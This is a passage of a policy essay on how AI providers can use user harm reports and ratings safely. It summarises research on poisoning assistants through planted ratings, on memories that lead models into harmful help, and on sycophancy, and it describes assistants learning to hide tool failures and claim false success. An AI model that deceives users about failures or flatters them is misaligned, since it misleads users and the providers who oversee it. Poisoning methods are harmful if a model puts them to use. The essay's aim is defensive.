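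The closest experimental evidence comes from simulations by Williams and colleagues involving a booking assistant. Users tended to rate the assistant badly when it admitted that the tool had failed, and they could not tell when it lied. They gave general ratings rather than harm flags, but harm flags would create the same incentive to hide failures. An assistant might also learn to change the subject, say goodbye early, or tell an upset user that there is no need to send a report.

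A provider should therefore treat an unflagged reply as unlabelled, not as a good example. It can take good examples from randomly chosen replies that reviewers have read, and bad ones from flags that reviewers have confirmed. This also limits the influence of people who flag often or deliberately send false flags. The button and form should stay outside the model's control so that it can't remove them. If flags fall after an update while a random audit finds as much harm as before, the provider should suspect that users are noticing or reporting less of it.

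### Checks before release

Most of these failures would show up in a test designed to find them. The checks below compare a new version with the one already in use.

| Check | How to run it | Reason to stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Reported faults | Run the tests built from earlier reports, including examples that the engineers have not seen | A fault has not improved, or an old one has returned |
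| Sycophancy | Object to correct answers, and ask the assistant to confirm delusions or endorse rash decisions | It gives way more often |
| Refusals | Send harmful requests together with harmless ones that resemble them | It helps with more harmful requests or refuses more harmless ones |
| Vulnerable users | Send the same request twice and change only the hints about who is asking | It gives worse advice to people who seem dependent or easily led |
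| Hidden failures | Make a tool fail where the simulated user can't see it | It claims success or steers the user away from the task |
| Odd habits | Count farewells, apologies and follow-up questions, and read the replies that the reward model scores highest | A habit has spread without helping users |
| Effect of approval | Train an otherwise identical version with no reward for approval | That version is clearly safer or more accurate |

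The provider should run these checks on the finished model, because OpenAI's changes caused problems only when combined. It should run them again after each update, even if the update is small or well intended.

An overall average can hide harm to a minority. If 2 per cent of users are vulnerable, a random sample of 500 conversations will include about ten of them. If the assistant gives harmful advice to eight of those ten and to no one else, the overall failure rate is 1.6 per cent, which a team could easily dismiss. At the same rate, a separate test with 500 vulnerable users would find about 400 failures.

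After the checks, the provider can release the new version to a small share of users. Ratings from this trial can help show whether the new version annoys users, but the provider also needs reviewers to read random replies from both versions. If harmful replies double from 0.2 to 0.4 per cent, reviewers need to read about 12,000 replies from each version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. Using a classifier to guide the sampling can reduce that number. Few teams will read that many replies for every update, so a trial without alarming results is weak evidence that rare harms have not increased, and the targeted tests matter more.

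The provider should decide in advance which results will stop the release and who can stop it. Otherwise a team that has spent months on an update will be tempted to explain away a bad result, especially when the ratings are good. At least one person who can stop the release should have read the conversations as well as the scores. The provider should also keep the previous version ready to use, since OpenAI took a day to restore one after deciding to.

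## Protecting the system from false and coordinated reports

Anyone who can use an assistant, including people who want to mislead the provider, can report its replies. A false report does little damage if a reviewer reads and closes it, but it can do much more if software counts it towards a decision or trains the shared model on it.

Some misleading reports are honest mistakes. A user may flag a correct warning about a medicine because they read different advice in an old leaflet. The provider should explain its decision and not hold the mistake against the user, whose next report may be correct.

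Other users flag a reply because they dislike it. They may be annoyed by a refusal or an unwelcome fact and see "Report harm" as the strongest complaint available. The provider can treat these reports as ordinary quality feedback, without penalizing the sender.

A campaign may try to suppress a lawful viewpoint. For example, members of an online group might agree to flag every reply that describes caste discrimination and tick "Unfair or prejudiced". If each member is a real person who sends one sincere report, a search for fake accounts would find nothing. The remedy is to have reviewers apply the written policy to the reply, however many people flagged it.

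Somebody may also use feedback to plant a behaviour in the model, such as repeating a false claim or writing insecure code. They can do this without convincing a reviewer if enough of their ratings get into the training data, so the provider has to catch those ratings before training.

The provider can seldom tell from a single flag which of these it is. It usually has to check the flagged reply and compare the flag with other reports.

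### What one user's ratings can change

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a person with an ordinary account could plant a behaviour that would reach every user. The researchers, from MIT and IBM, simulated an attacker who could write prompts and rate the replies but had no access to the training system. They trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 rated replies. The attacker supplied 200 of the ratings, and the rest came from a public dataset that represented other users.

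| What the attacker planted | Model chose it from two options | Model produced it in open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in an invented animal | 65%, up from 5% | Not with this number of ratings |
| False financial news | 81%, up from 34% | Not with this number of ratings |
| Code that omits a security check | 53% | 60% |

The changes appeared in new conversations unrelated to the attacker. Planting was easiest when the model could already do what the attacker wanted, such as write insecure code. Invented facts were harder to plant. In a preliminary test, the researchers needed 5,000 planted ratings in a set of 10,000 to get planted content into 16 per cent of the model's open-ended answers.

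The attack still worked when honest ratings far outnumbered planted ones. With 100 planted ratings and 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false financial news 73 per cent of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because the planted ratings all pushed the model in the same direction, while most of the ordinary ones were about other subjects and so did not counteract them.

This experiment differed from commercial training in important ways. The models were small, and the largest effects came from a forced choice between two answers. Most tests used one training method, and a second method produced weaker effects, with planted content in 5 per cent of open-ended answers. The researchers could not test commercial providers' private safeguards, which may filter ratings or limit how many come from one person. The results are good evidence that unfiltered ratings can change what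 a model presents as fact, but they do not show how easily a customer could do this to ChatGPT or Claude.

### Early attempts to separate helpers from trolls

In August 2022, Meta put a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 on a public website for adults in the United States. Clicking thumbs-down opened a list of reasons that included "Rude / Inappropriate". According to *BlenderBot 3* (2022), users gave that reason for 0.16 per cent of the larger model's messages. Meta saved the feedback for later training instead of updating the chatbot as people used it.

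In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) asked paid workers to judge many of the same messages, with three workers rating each one. At least two of the three rated 45.8 per cent of the messages that users had flagged as inappropriate as "good", compared with 82.5 per cent of those that had received no user feedback. The flags were therefore informative, but the workers disagreed with almost half of them.

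Trolls explain little of that disagreement. The researchers separated out hostile conversations, in which a safety classifier had marked more than 5 per cent of the messages. Workers disputed 50 per cent of the flags for inappropriate messages in these conversations and 44 per cent in the rest. People who sincerely disagree about harm probably account for much of the remaining disagreement.

Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, looked for ways to discount unreliable users. They took messages that paid workers had already labelled as safe or unsafe and assigned them to invented users, about ten per user. "Helpers" kept the correct labels, while "trolls", who supplied half of the data, corrupted theirs in various ways. The researchers then trained a classifier on 200 of these labels and tested it on clean data.

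Their main filters train a model on most of the data, use it to predict the labels for the rest, and compare those predictions with the labels that users gave. One filter removes every label that disagrees with the prediction. Another removes everything from users whose labels disagree too often. A combined filter removes the worst users and then the suspicious labels of everyone else. The table shows the classifier's error rate after each filter.

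| What the trolls did | No filter | Remove labels | Remove users | Remove both | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (all users were helpers) | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% |
| Reversed most labels | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 8% |
| Reversed most labels on difficult messages | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 5% |
| Labelled carelessly | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| Called everything safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
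| Called everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| Sent only disguised unsafe messages and called them safe | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 5% |

The combined filter worked well in most cases, which supports the idea that a user's other labels help show whether a doubtful one is honest. In the last row, all three filters made the results worse. Ju and colleagues suggest that this was partly because the data contained no correctly labelled examples of such disguised messages. A provider would face a similar problem if users praised subtly harmful replies that nobody else had flagged.

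The filters also discarded good data. When trolls reversed most labels, only 54 per cent of what the combined filter removed was troll data, and when trolls called everything safe, the figure was 40 per cent. If trolls made up much less than half of all users, a filter this crude might discard far more honest labels than false ones.

Xu and colleagues tested filtering by user on real feedback from BlenderBot 3. A reward model trained on raw thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs judged 80.7 per cent of test messages correctly, and removing unreliable users raised this to 82.0 per cent. A reward model trained on paid workers' labels reached 88.8 per cent with only about a quarter as many labels. The comparison favours the model trained on workers' labels, because workers also supplied the correct answers for the test. Even so, a provider with a limited budget would probably gain more from having people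 review a sample of the feedback than from improving its filter.

Companies do not always filter out adversarial feedback. When Meta later trained on heart reactions, Han and colleagues left adversarial examples in the reward model's data to keep the process simple.

### Limits on each account

The simplest defence is to limit how much one account can influence a count. Suppose five accounts send 60 reports each, complaining that the assistant should not discuss caste discrimination. Another 100 people send one report each because the assistant changed their surnames. The first complaint leads by 300 to 100 if the provider counts every report, but trails by 5 to 100 if it counts each account once.

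The cap fails if the five people create 300 accounts and send one report from each. The count is again 300 to 100, and each account now looks like an ordinary user's. With a cap of c reports per account, an attacker needs more than 100/c accounts to send more reports than the 100 people. That is 101 accounts with a cap of one, or 11 with a cap of ten.

Providers can make fake accounts harder to use by requiring a phone number or leaving new accounts out of their counts. Both measures also affect honest people, who may have just joined or may not want a phone number attached to a report about a sexual conversation. The provider also has to apply the per-account cap before it detaches reports from accounts, or replace each account's identity with a random code. Otherwise, it can't tell whether 60 reports came from one person or 60.

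Research on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks chatbots by visitors' votes, gives some idea of how well such limits work. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) recommends basing the limit on ordinary users' behaviour, for example by setting it at their median number of actions, which would restrict up to half of them. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) tested detecting repetitive voting and removing unusual votes. These measures reduced rigging, but some strategies still raised a chatbot by more than six places. Harm reports differ from votes in a ranking, but a provider collecting them has the same difficulty telling a determined group from the public.

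A cap should limit how much one person's reports count in complaint totals and training, not how many reports they can file. Someone whose companion app has threatened them 60 times should be able to report all 60 incidents. The provider can keep every report as evidence and still count that person once when it compares complaints. In training, a cap of one rating per account would have reduced the 200 planted ratings in *LLM Hypnosis* to one, unless the attacker had more accounts.

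### Past accuracy and agreement

A provider can also give more weight to people whose earlier reports were accurate. One simple formula is:

weight = (confirmed reports + 1) / (reviewed reports + 2)

A user's weight is the number of their reports that were confirmed plus one, divided by the total number reviewed plus two. A new user therefore starts at 0.5. Someone with nine of ten reports confirmed has a weight of 0.83, and someone with none of eight confirmed has a weight of 0.1. The added one and two keep a single decision from moving anyone's weight to 0 or 1.

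Weighting reports by each user's past accuracy helps against people who repeatedly send nonsense, but most users report too rarely to build up a record. A patient attacker can send accurate reports for a month before sending false ones. A rejected report also lowers a user's weight, even if the user made an honest mistake or the reviewer was wrong.

Agreement among unconnected users is harder to fake than a large number of reports. The provider can look for accounts that share a device or payment card, appeared at about the same time, or send identical text, and count each cluster as one source. Only one user sees each chat reply, so users have to agree about a kind of fault, such as changed surnames, rather than about a particular reply. Collecting device and payment data intrudes on the privacy of people who may be reporting something intimate.

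Coordination is not evidence that reports are false. An advocacy group might ask its Dalit members to check whether the assistant changed their surnames in job applications, and to report any changes using a sentence the group had drafted. A hundred similar reports could arrive on the same day, and all of them could be true. The provider should count them as fewer than 100 independent discoveries but still test whether the assistant changes surnames.

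### Defences during training

Some recent defences limit the damage from false labels without identifying who sent them. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies a training method that uses pairs of answers, one of which people preferred, without a separate reward model. An attacker can reverse some of these preferences. In the simple models the paper analyses, the effect of reversing a pair depends on how much its two answers differ, so the provider can calculate the effect before training. If the provider expects at most K false labels, it removes the K pairs that could do the most damage.

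The researchers tested this on 160,000 preferences after reversing 30 per cent of them, which they describe as a severe stress test. They measured how far the resulting model was from one trained on clean data, where 0 means no difference. When the attacker had reversed the most influential pairs, removal reduced the distance from 0.155 to 0.018. Removal helped much less against an attack that steered the model towards a chosen behaviour. The distance was 0.118 when removal was combined with a penalty for moving far from the starting model, compared with 0.130 for the penalty alone.

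The defence removes 48,000 pairs in this example, whether their labels are true or false. It first removes the pairs whose answers differ most, which could easily include a dangerous reply paired with a safe one. Yang and colleagues also tested a version that gives these pairs less weight instead of removing them. It retained more clean data but left a distance of 0.064 in the first attack. For smaller attacks, the lost information can do more harm than the defence prevents, and the guarantee fails if the provider underestimates K. The mathematical results apply only to simple models, and the tests on more complex ones are preliminary.

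### Review, delay and rollback

A reviewer who checks feedback before training can stop many honest mistakes and expressions of dislike from becoming labels. Planted feedback is harder to recognise because each rating may look harmless alone. If 100 of 10,100 ratings are planted, a reviewer who reads a random 1 per cent will see about one planted rating. Sorting the ratings by subject first would put all 100 together, making it easy to notice so many ratings of the same financial claim. The provider also has to check the praise it trains on, since a team that reviews only harm reports would miss an attacker who rewards bad replies.

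Waiting several weeks before training gives staff time to notice a campaign and makes it harder for attackers to learn from each update and adjust. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) calculated the most damage that an attacker who watches every update could do, then chose training settings that balanced limiting this damage against accuracy on honest data. They tested the approach on simple models, including a small reward model for helpfulness, so it is still untested on a large assistant.

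Delay leaves real faults in place for longer. When a reviewer confirms an urgent harm, the provider can reduce this problem by using a temporary block or a new instruction and saving the training data for later.

If an update contains a planted behaviour, restoring the previous model also discards all the update's improvements. The provider should record which reports and ratings went into each training run, so that it can remove the suspect ones and train again. Neither restoring nor retraining the model can repair insecure code that people have already copied into their own software.

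In *LLM Hypnosis*, scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed after the attack, so a standard benchmark would not have revealed it. To detect such an attack, a provider can train one version of the model without the latest feedback and compare the two versions' answers on subjects that received unusually many ratings. A sudden reluctance to discuss a lawful subject that many people have flagged is a sign that a campaign has succeeded.

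### When only a few people recognise the harm

Defences based on agreement or reputation can silence people who correctly report a harm that others don't see. One proposal for Chatbot Arena assumes that ordinary users have similar preferences and treats those who differ as suspicious. A Dalit user who objects to the surname "Sharma" would also differ from most users, and a cancer patient hurt by a remark about diet might too.

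The choice of judges largely determines whether the provider acts on Singha's report. Suppose the provider shows the report to five randomly chosen users and acts only if at least three agree that the reply was harmful. If 5 per cent of users understand what the surname conveys, the provider will act on about one such report in 860. If it instead asks five people who each have an 80 per cent chance of recognising the harm, it will act 94 per cent of the time.

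Reputation scores can make the error last. If reviewers close three of Singha's reports as spelling mistakes, the formula above lowers his weight from 0.5 to 0.2. Five people with the same record would then count as much as two newcomers. Their later reports would get less attention, so anyone would be less likely to discover that the earlier decisions were wrong.

Ju and colleagues' filters could wrongly flag users who are right but in the minority, though they did not test for this. The method compares each user's labels with the predictions of a model trained mostly on other people's labels. If most people overlook a harm, the model's predictions will probably omit it too, and the filter will classify those who report it as unreliable.

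The best protection is to check the reported fault directly whenever possible. The provider can confirm from its log that the assistant changed Singha's surname, and can use fictional applications to test whether it does the same to others. Once the provider has checked, the number of reports hardly matters. For harms it can't verify this way, such as a hurtful remark, the provider should ask reviewers who know the subject or have had similar experiences. Campaigners may claim that experience too, so reviewers should explain their reasons as well as vote.

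A low weight may delay the review of a report, but it should never be the reason for closing one. Only deliberate deception, such as an altered transcript, should lower a user's weight, and a successful appeal should restore it. The provider should have knowledgeable people review a random sample of the reports that its filters discounted, and compare the results across languages and regions. If 30 per cent of the discounted reports in one language turn out to be correct, compared with 3 per cent in another, the filter is suppressing valid complaints from speakers of the first language.

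A person needs to review reports of severe harm, such as the assistant encouraging a child to commit suicide, even if there is only one report and regardless of who sent it. Attackers could exploit this rule by flooding the urgent queue. If five accounts each sent 60 such reports, and each report took 20 minutes to review, reviewing them all would take 100 hours. The provider can start with one report from each account, which takes 100 minutes, while software searches the other 295 for different conversations or signs of immediate danger. Reviewers should immediately read any reports the search finds and sample the rest before closing them, because someone who has sent 59 false reports can still send a true one.

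## Letting a user's own account of harm change their assistant

The provider can act on a report with little checking when the change affects only the sender's own assistant. If somebody finds jokes about their weight hurtful, the assistant can stop making them, whether or not anyone else would mind. The decision is harder when a user wants to remove something that protects them, such as a warning.

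### Why the user's word should count

Cha argues that people should have much more say in what counts as harm in their own conversations. Researchers usually test for harm by sending invented prompts to a model that knows nothing about the user, then comparing the results for broad groups, such as women and men. She thinks these tests miss much of the harm a personalised assistant can do.

A reply can be harmful because of what came before it. One curry suggestion means little, but a user who gets one every week may feel insulted if they suspect their surname is the reason. Within the same group, one person may welcome dishes from their family's country while another feels stereotyped. A low income or other personal circumstances can make the same reply hurt in a different way.

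One person's view can also change. Cha gives the example of a user who at first likes food suggestions from their own culture but finds them reductive after learning to recognise small everyday slights. If the assistant had recorded that the user likes these suggestions, that record would then be out of date.

She proposes that users should be able to flag a harmful moment and optionally explain it. The assistant would treat the flag as that person's interpretation and adjust later conversations. Users could also read descriptions of harm by people with similar experiences, such as "It guesses what I eat from my name", and adopt, edit or refuse them. They could change their minds later or refuse personalisation altogether.

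Cha limits her proposal to ambiguous cases, setting aside slurs, explicit stereotypes and abuse, which most people agree are harmful. She did not build or test a system, so her paper can't show that acting on flags would reduce harm. The PLURIHARMS study offers some support, because people's own earlier ratings predicted their later ones better than group averages did.

### Who does the correcting

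An assistant could instead learn silently from signs of discomfort. Cha objects that users might have to suffer the same harm many times before the assistant adapted, and that people whom its defaults fit poorly would suffer most.

Suppose two people each get 20 replies a day. One finds one reply in 500 hurtful. The other, whose background the assistant often misjudges, finds one in 50 hurtful. Over a year, the first person has about 15 replies to correct and the second has 146. At two minutes each, that takes the first person half an hour and the second nearly five hours. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, warn that this kind of feedback can become volunteer labour that the provider profits from.

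The second person may also have to reveal more about themselves, such as a religion, a disability or an illness, to explain what was wrong, while someone the defaults suit doesn't have to say anything. Cha adds that a system may infer people's identity from what they object to. She cites earlier researchers who describe a double bind in which people who refuse personalisation get defaults made for the majority, and those who accept it risk being stereotyped.

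The provider can reduce both problems by changing the default when many users make the same correction. It can also save rules about the assistant instead of facts about the user, since "Don't guess my background" reveals less than "I am Dalit". Some rules are still revealing, because a user who asks the assistant never to suggest alcohol might be Muslim, pregnant or recovering from an addiction. The provider should therefore protect even a short list of rules as sensitive data.

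A harm report should stay open after the assistant adopts a personal rule in response to it. If the rule stops the assistant from insulting one user, that user will stop reporting the problem, but the assistant may still insult other users.

### Examining harms together

Shared descriptions could save users some explaining. In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a related idea with 45 students at a US university. The students looked for harms in pictures from Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. They worked individually for 40 minutes, then had three weeks to discuss one another's reports in an online forum.

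The software placed pictures from two prompts side by side, gave examples of known harms and showed which subjects other students had covered. Students used its report form to describe what they had seen, why it could be harmful and to whom, and how the pictures would look with the problem fixed. The researchers included the last question because a suggested fix often shows what the person objected to. An assistant could ask "What would you have liked instead?" for the same reason.

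The students wrote 164 reports, 74 per cent of which compared different prompts. One student from Pakistan saw nothing wrong with the pictures of "Pakistani people" until comparing them with the pictures of "Indian people", which were of much better quality. Each set of pictures could look harmless alone, as could each of the two Gemini descriptions of an entrepreneur.

Seventeen students posted 62 comments on 43 of the reports. Seven of the nine most frequent commenters had written only one or two reports, and several said they preferred commenting. This suggests that some people would rather respond to a description of harm than write one.

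Ready-made descriptions can also narrow what people notice. Students who viewed many examples found harms at a higher rate, but they often submitted close variations on what they had seen. Race and gender accounted for more than two-thirds of the tags for affected groups, and no report combined disability with education.

Other people's votes can also hide a harm. Deng and colleagues paid 84 people to check the reports, and on average about 80 per cent of the checkers said they could understand why the reporter saw harm. In a few cases, most checkers could not understand a harm that was clear to everyone on the research team. The researchers suspect that these reporters belonged to groups with few members among the checkers. A provider should therefore not delete a shared description because most users don't recognise it. It should show some rare descriptions next to the popular ones, or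 people with unusual complaints will still have to write their own.

Students tried an average of five sets of prompts for each report. The researchers showed the results to ten people who evaluate generative AI for a living, and most questioned how companies could measure and pay for this work fairly. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) describes a process in which AI agents suggest what to test, point out possible failures and draft the report. A similar draft could help a user put a harm into words, but someone who is tired or upset might accept a draft that misses the point.

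*WeAudit* tested pictures rather than chats, and its reports went to developers without changing any user's own assistant. The study therefore can't show whether people would adopt descriptions that improve their later conversations.

### Learning the wrong lesson

A user who flags a suggestion of pho, a Vietnamese noodle soup, may dislike pho, be tired of Vietnamese food, object to a guess about their ethnicity or want a meal without meat. If the assistant silently chooses one explanation, it will often be wrong, and the user may never learn why its suggestions changed. The assistant should propose a one-sentence rule and let the user edit it before saving. Until the user confirms a rule, the flag should affect only the current conversation.

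A correct rule can become outdated. Someone who, after a miscarriage, asks the assistant not to mention babies may become pregnant a year later and want to talk about it. An expiry date would help, but the prompt "Do you still want to avoid babies?" could arrive on a terrible day. For painful subjects, the assistant should wait until the user brings them up, answer normally and then offer to remove the rule. The provider can list other old rules in the settings for the user to review.

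An assistant may also save a sensitive guess that the user never confirmed. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 US students use a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks. Two models then inferred the students' political views from these chats. Of the students, 71 per cent said GPT-4.1 Mini understood their views somewhat accurately, and 45 per cent said the same of Claude Sonnet 4. The provider can't stop a model from picking up such hints while it reads a conversation, but it can keep the guesses out of memory. The assistant should save the reason for a rule only if the user asks it to.

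### Disagreement that the user needs

If a user flags every correction as harmful, an assistant that adapts to these reports may stop correcting that user. Training on user approval probably contributed to this kind of sycophancy in the GPT-4o update, but memory can encourage it without any further training.

Jain and colleagues measured this with personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They used a language model to check each reply for any statement that the user had done something wrong. They then gave five models a memory profile of a student. Overly agreeable advice increased by 45 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 per cent for GPT-4.1 Mini. It did not change significantly for GPT-5.1 or Llama 4 Scout, although Llama became more agreeable when it received the student's conversations instead.

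The students' chats were real, but only 38 students took part. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used invented users and a much larger test. They sent 14 models 3,298 messages designed to tempt a model into agreeing when it should not. A language model with notes on whether each claim was valid graded the replies, and its grades matched those of the majority of human judges in about 92 per cent of a sample.

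Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the user's message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The rate rose in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points (Claude Opus 4.6) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the cause was not just the extra text. The effect was almost the same whether the stakes were medium or high.

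Even without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately in 34 per cent of cases when the user seemed closed to disagreement and in 14 per cent when the user seemed open to it. A saved rule such as "Don't contradict me" might have a similar effect in every conversation, but the researchers did not test one.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest limiting or leaving out the profile when a question calls for correction. The provider should also let users choose how the assistant disagrees, with a rule such as "Correct me gently", but not whether it does. To check that such a rule affects only the wording, the provider can send the assistant the same 500 false claims with and without it. If the assistant corrects 450 without the rule and 400 with it, the rule is suppressing corrections.

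### Memories that make danger look harmless

Personal details can show that advice is risky for a particular user, as in Kempermann and colleagues' study of imaginary clients, but they can also make a model accept a request it should refuse.

Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, tested this with memories of ordinary life, such as hobbies, work and future plans. They used the chat histories of ten invented people and harmful requests from existing safety tests. Five models answered the requests without memories, and then with three memories retrieved by each of five memory systems. An automatic judge counted the replies that gave harmful help.

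| Model | Harmful replies without memories | With memories, across the five systems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5–29.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 26.8–29.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9–24.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0–22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4–30.9% |

The relative increases ranged from 16 to 244 per cent. For DeepSeek's replies about self-harm, the rate rose from 1 per cent to between 20 and 40 per cent. Nobody had tampered with the memories or tried to trick the models. In one example, a system had stored a memory that a user called Audrey liked hiking. It treated a dangerous request as a question about campfires and answered it in detail.

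The researchers then added conversations about a single theme, such as depression or money trouble, to some of the histories. Harmful replies increased mainly when the theme was related to the request. In another test, they reworded the requests to suit each invented person. Harmful replies increased most for Deborah, who had lost close family and friends and relied heavily on the assistant for emotional support. So the people most likely to tell an assistant why something hurts them may also be those whose stored memories weaken its safeguards most.

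These results come from single requests, invented users and models that companies have since replaced, so they don't measure the risk in a current product. The comparison is still informative because each model answered the same requests with and without memories. The amount of detail in the memories also seemed to matter. Of the five systems, the one that stored the most abstract memories had the lowest rate of harmful replies for every model except GPT-4o.

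Guo and colleagues also tried a partial remedy. Before GPT-4o-mini answered, the software identified memories that might make the request look acceptable and reminded the model not to use them to justify a harmful answer. Harmful replies fell by about 27 per cent on average across three memory systems. Two of the systems still used their memories about as well to answer ordinary questions, but the third's score on that task fell by almost a fifth.

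A provider could also check each request twice, once without the user's memories and once with them, and follow the stricter result. The first check prevents the memory of Audrey's hiking from making a dangerous request seem acceptable. The second can catch a danger that is visible only in context, such as a question about medicines from someone who wrote about suicide the day before. Using both checks would cause more unnecessary refusals. If each check causes the assistant to refuse 2 per cent of harmless requests, the two together could cause it to refuse up to 4 per cent.

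### Four ways to store a preference

The provider can store a user's preference in several ways, which differ in how easily the user can inspect and undo them.

| Mechanism | Can the user see it? | Can the user undo it? | What does it reveal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction in memory, which the model reads before it replies | Yes, if the product displays its memories, but it may be one of hundreds | Deleting it is easy, but old chats and summaries may contain the same preference | Everything in the sentence, often including the reason |
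| An editable list of rules, separate from other memories | Yes, with the date and scope of each rule | Yes, one rule at a time | Less, if the rules describe the assistant and not the user |
| A per-user reward model, trained to score replies as this user would | No, because its numbers don't form readable rules | Only by deleting or retraining it | A great deal, since it needs many ratings and may encode traits that the user never mentioned |
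| A choice among preset policies, such as "Never guess my background" | Yes, in words that the provider has tested | Yes, by choosing another policy | Little, because many people share each setting |

With a per-user reward model, the assistant would write several replies and show the one the reward model scored highest for that person. This could capture preferences people find hard to put into words, but few users would supply enough data. Hong and colleagues found about one dislike per 600 conversations. At that rate, someone who has five conversations a day would need almost 33 years to produce 100 dislikes. Even 100 ratings per person gave only rough predictions in the PLURIHARMS study. The provider could fill the gaps with data from similar users, but Kirk and colleagues warn that this amounts to profiling people without their consent.

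Preset policies require the least effort and disclosure from users, but they can't cover every complaint. An editable list of rules can cover the rest. When many users add the same rule, the provider can turn it into a preset or, better, make it the default. A general memory is a poor place for rules about harm, because users may not find them there and the model may read them together with personal details that weaken its judgement.

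### What users cannot switch off

All of these mechanisms need safety rules that no user's preferences can switch off. Kirk and colleagues propose three tiers. The company that makes the model must block output that is very likely to be illegal, such as threats of violence. That company, or another that builds an app with the model, can add its own requirements and restrictions. Users then choose what they want within those limits.

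The proposal is about who should decide, and its top tier would not settle every safety question. A reply that omits a warning about a dangerous dose is seldom illegal, so each company would have to decide whether users can switch off such warnings.

The middle tier is useful for exceptions. Hospital pharmacists may need detailed information about overdoses without the usual warnings. A company that builds an app for hospitals can check who its users are and relax the rule for them, which is safer than having a general assistant believe anyone who claims to be a pharmacist.

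Providers may also be tempted to make too many rules fixed, for example to protect themselves from lawsuits. Cha is wary of giving platforms sole power to decide which harms matter, and would prefer that communities govern these systems. As a smaller step, providers can publish their fixed rules with a reason for each, so users can challenge any that protect only the company.

A model can fail to obey a written limit. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, the memories weakened the safeguards even though no user had asked to switch one off. The provider therefore has to test fixed protections with realistic memories and rules in place.

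### A user who objects to food suggestions

Suppose Linh asks her assistant for quick dinner recipes and keeps getting Vietnamese ones, although she has never mentioned her background. She flags a reply and writes, "Stop guessing what I eat from my name."

The assistant should propose storing "Don't use guesses about my background to suggest food" rather than "The user is Vietnamese and dislikes Vietnamese food", which would preserve the guess she objected to and add a second. If her profile already contains a guess about her ethnicity, the provider should delete it.

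Her complaint was about food, so the rule should cover food in all her conversations. The assistant might also be guessing which films or music she likes, so the confirmation can offer a wider rule. She would see the proposed sentence with the choices "For food", "For all suggestions" and "Don't save". If she ignores the question, the assistant should follow the rule for the rest of the conversation and save nothing.

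The rule doesn't need to expire early, because keeping it too long does little harm. Linh would still sometimes get Vietnamese recipes, as anyone might. A yearly reminder in the settings is enough.

If she later asks how to make her grandmother's pho, the assistant should tell her. Her request conflicts with the rule only if the assistant has misread the rule as a ban on Vietnamese food. The assistant should also not conclude from this one request that she wants the old suggestions back. If she has said she is allergic to peanuts, it should keep using that information, because she stated it herself.

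### A user who objects to warnings

Suppose Martin has back pain and asks how to spread ten 500 mg paracetamol tablets over a day. The usual adult maximum is eight. The assistant gives a long warning about liver failure and asks whether he has a problem with medicines. He flags the reply and writes, "These warnings are harmful. They make me panic, and I know my own body. Never show me one again."

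Martin is the best judge of whether the warning made him panic, and the question about his habits may have been insulting. But he can't tell from how he feels whether ten tablets are safe, because paracetamol can damage the liver before a person feels ill. So the assistant should keep the warning but change the wording.

It can store "Keep medicine warnings short and calm, and don't speculate about my habits." It should not store his request for no warnings, even marked as refused, because the model might later treat it as permission. It doesn't need to store his back pain, panic or the number of tablets.

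The rule changes only how the assistant words warnings about medicines. The confirmation should make this limit clear, so that Martin doesn't take silence to mean a dose is safe: "I can keep these warnings to one calm sentence. I'll still tell you if an amount could be dangerous." He can then save, change or decline the rule.

The assistant can keep his preference for calm wording until he changes it, but it should keep facts about his treatment for a much shorter time. If he says a doctor has approved a higher dose, the assistant can take that into account in the current conversation, but it should still state the usual maximum and suggest that he confirm the dose with a pharmacist. It should not save the approval, because his prescription or health may change.

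If he asks the following week about twelve tablets, the warning should be short but still state the danger. If he has already taken them, the assistant should tell him to get urgent medical advice even if he feels well, and this takes priority over any preference about length. It need not repeat the same warning in every reply in a conversation, but it should warn him again if he mentions a larger amount or another medicine.

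Martin's report should still go to a reviewer, because other people may also find the long warning frightening. A shorter, calmer version might be better for everyone, but the provider would have to test whether people notice and follow it as often as the long one.

### Which requests to honour

In both cases, the assistant should honour the request unless doing so would make serious harm to the user or anyone else more likely. If it would, the assistant should still honour any part of the request that doesn't raise that risk. Under this rule, Linh gets everything she asked for, and Martin gets calmer wording but can't turn off the warning.

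The word "serious" leaves adults free to take ordinary risks. Someone with a cold can ask the assistant to stop suggesting a doctor, and someone who enjoys wine can ask it not to mention alcohol limits with every recipe. The assistant might occasionally omit useful advice, but it would no longer lecture people about their own choices.

The rule is harder to apply to someone like Sam, who has lived with suicidal thoughts for years. Sam once called a crisis line, and the police came to the door. Seeing a crisis number in a chat now brings back that night, so Sam asks the assistant never to show one again. Agreeing could remove a source of help in an emergency, while refusing could lead Sam to stop mentioning the thoughts.

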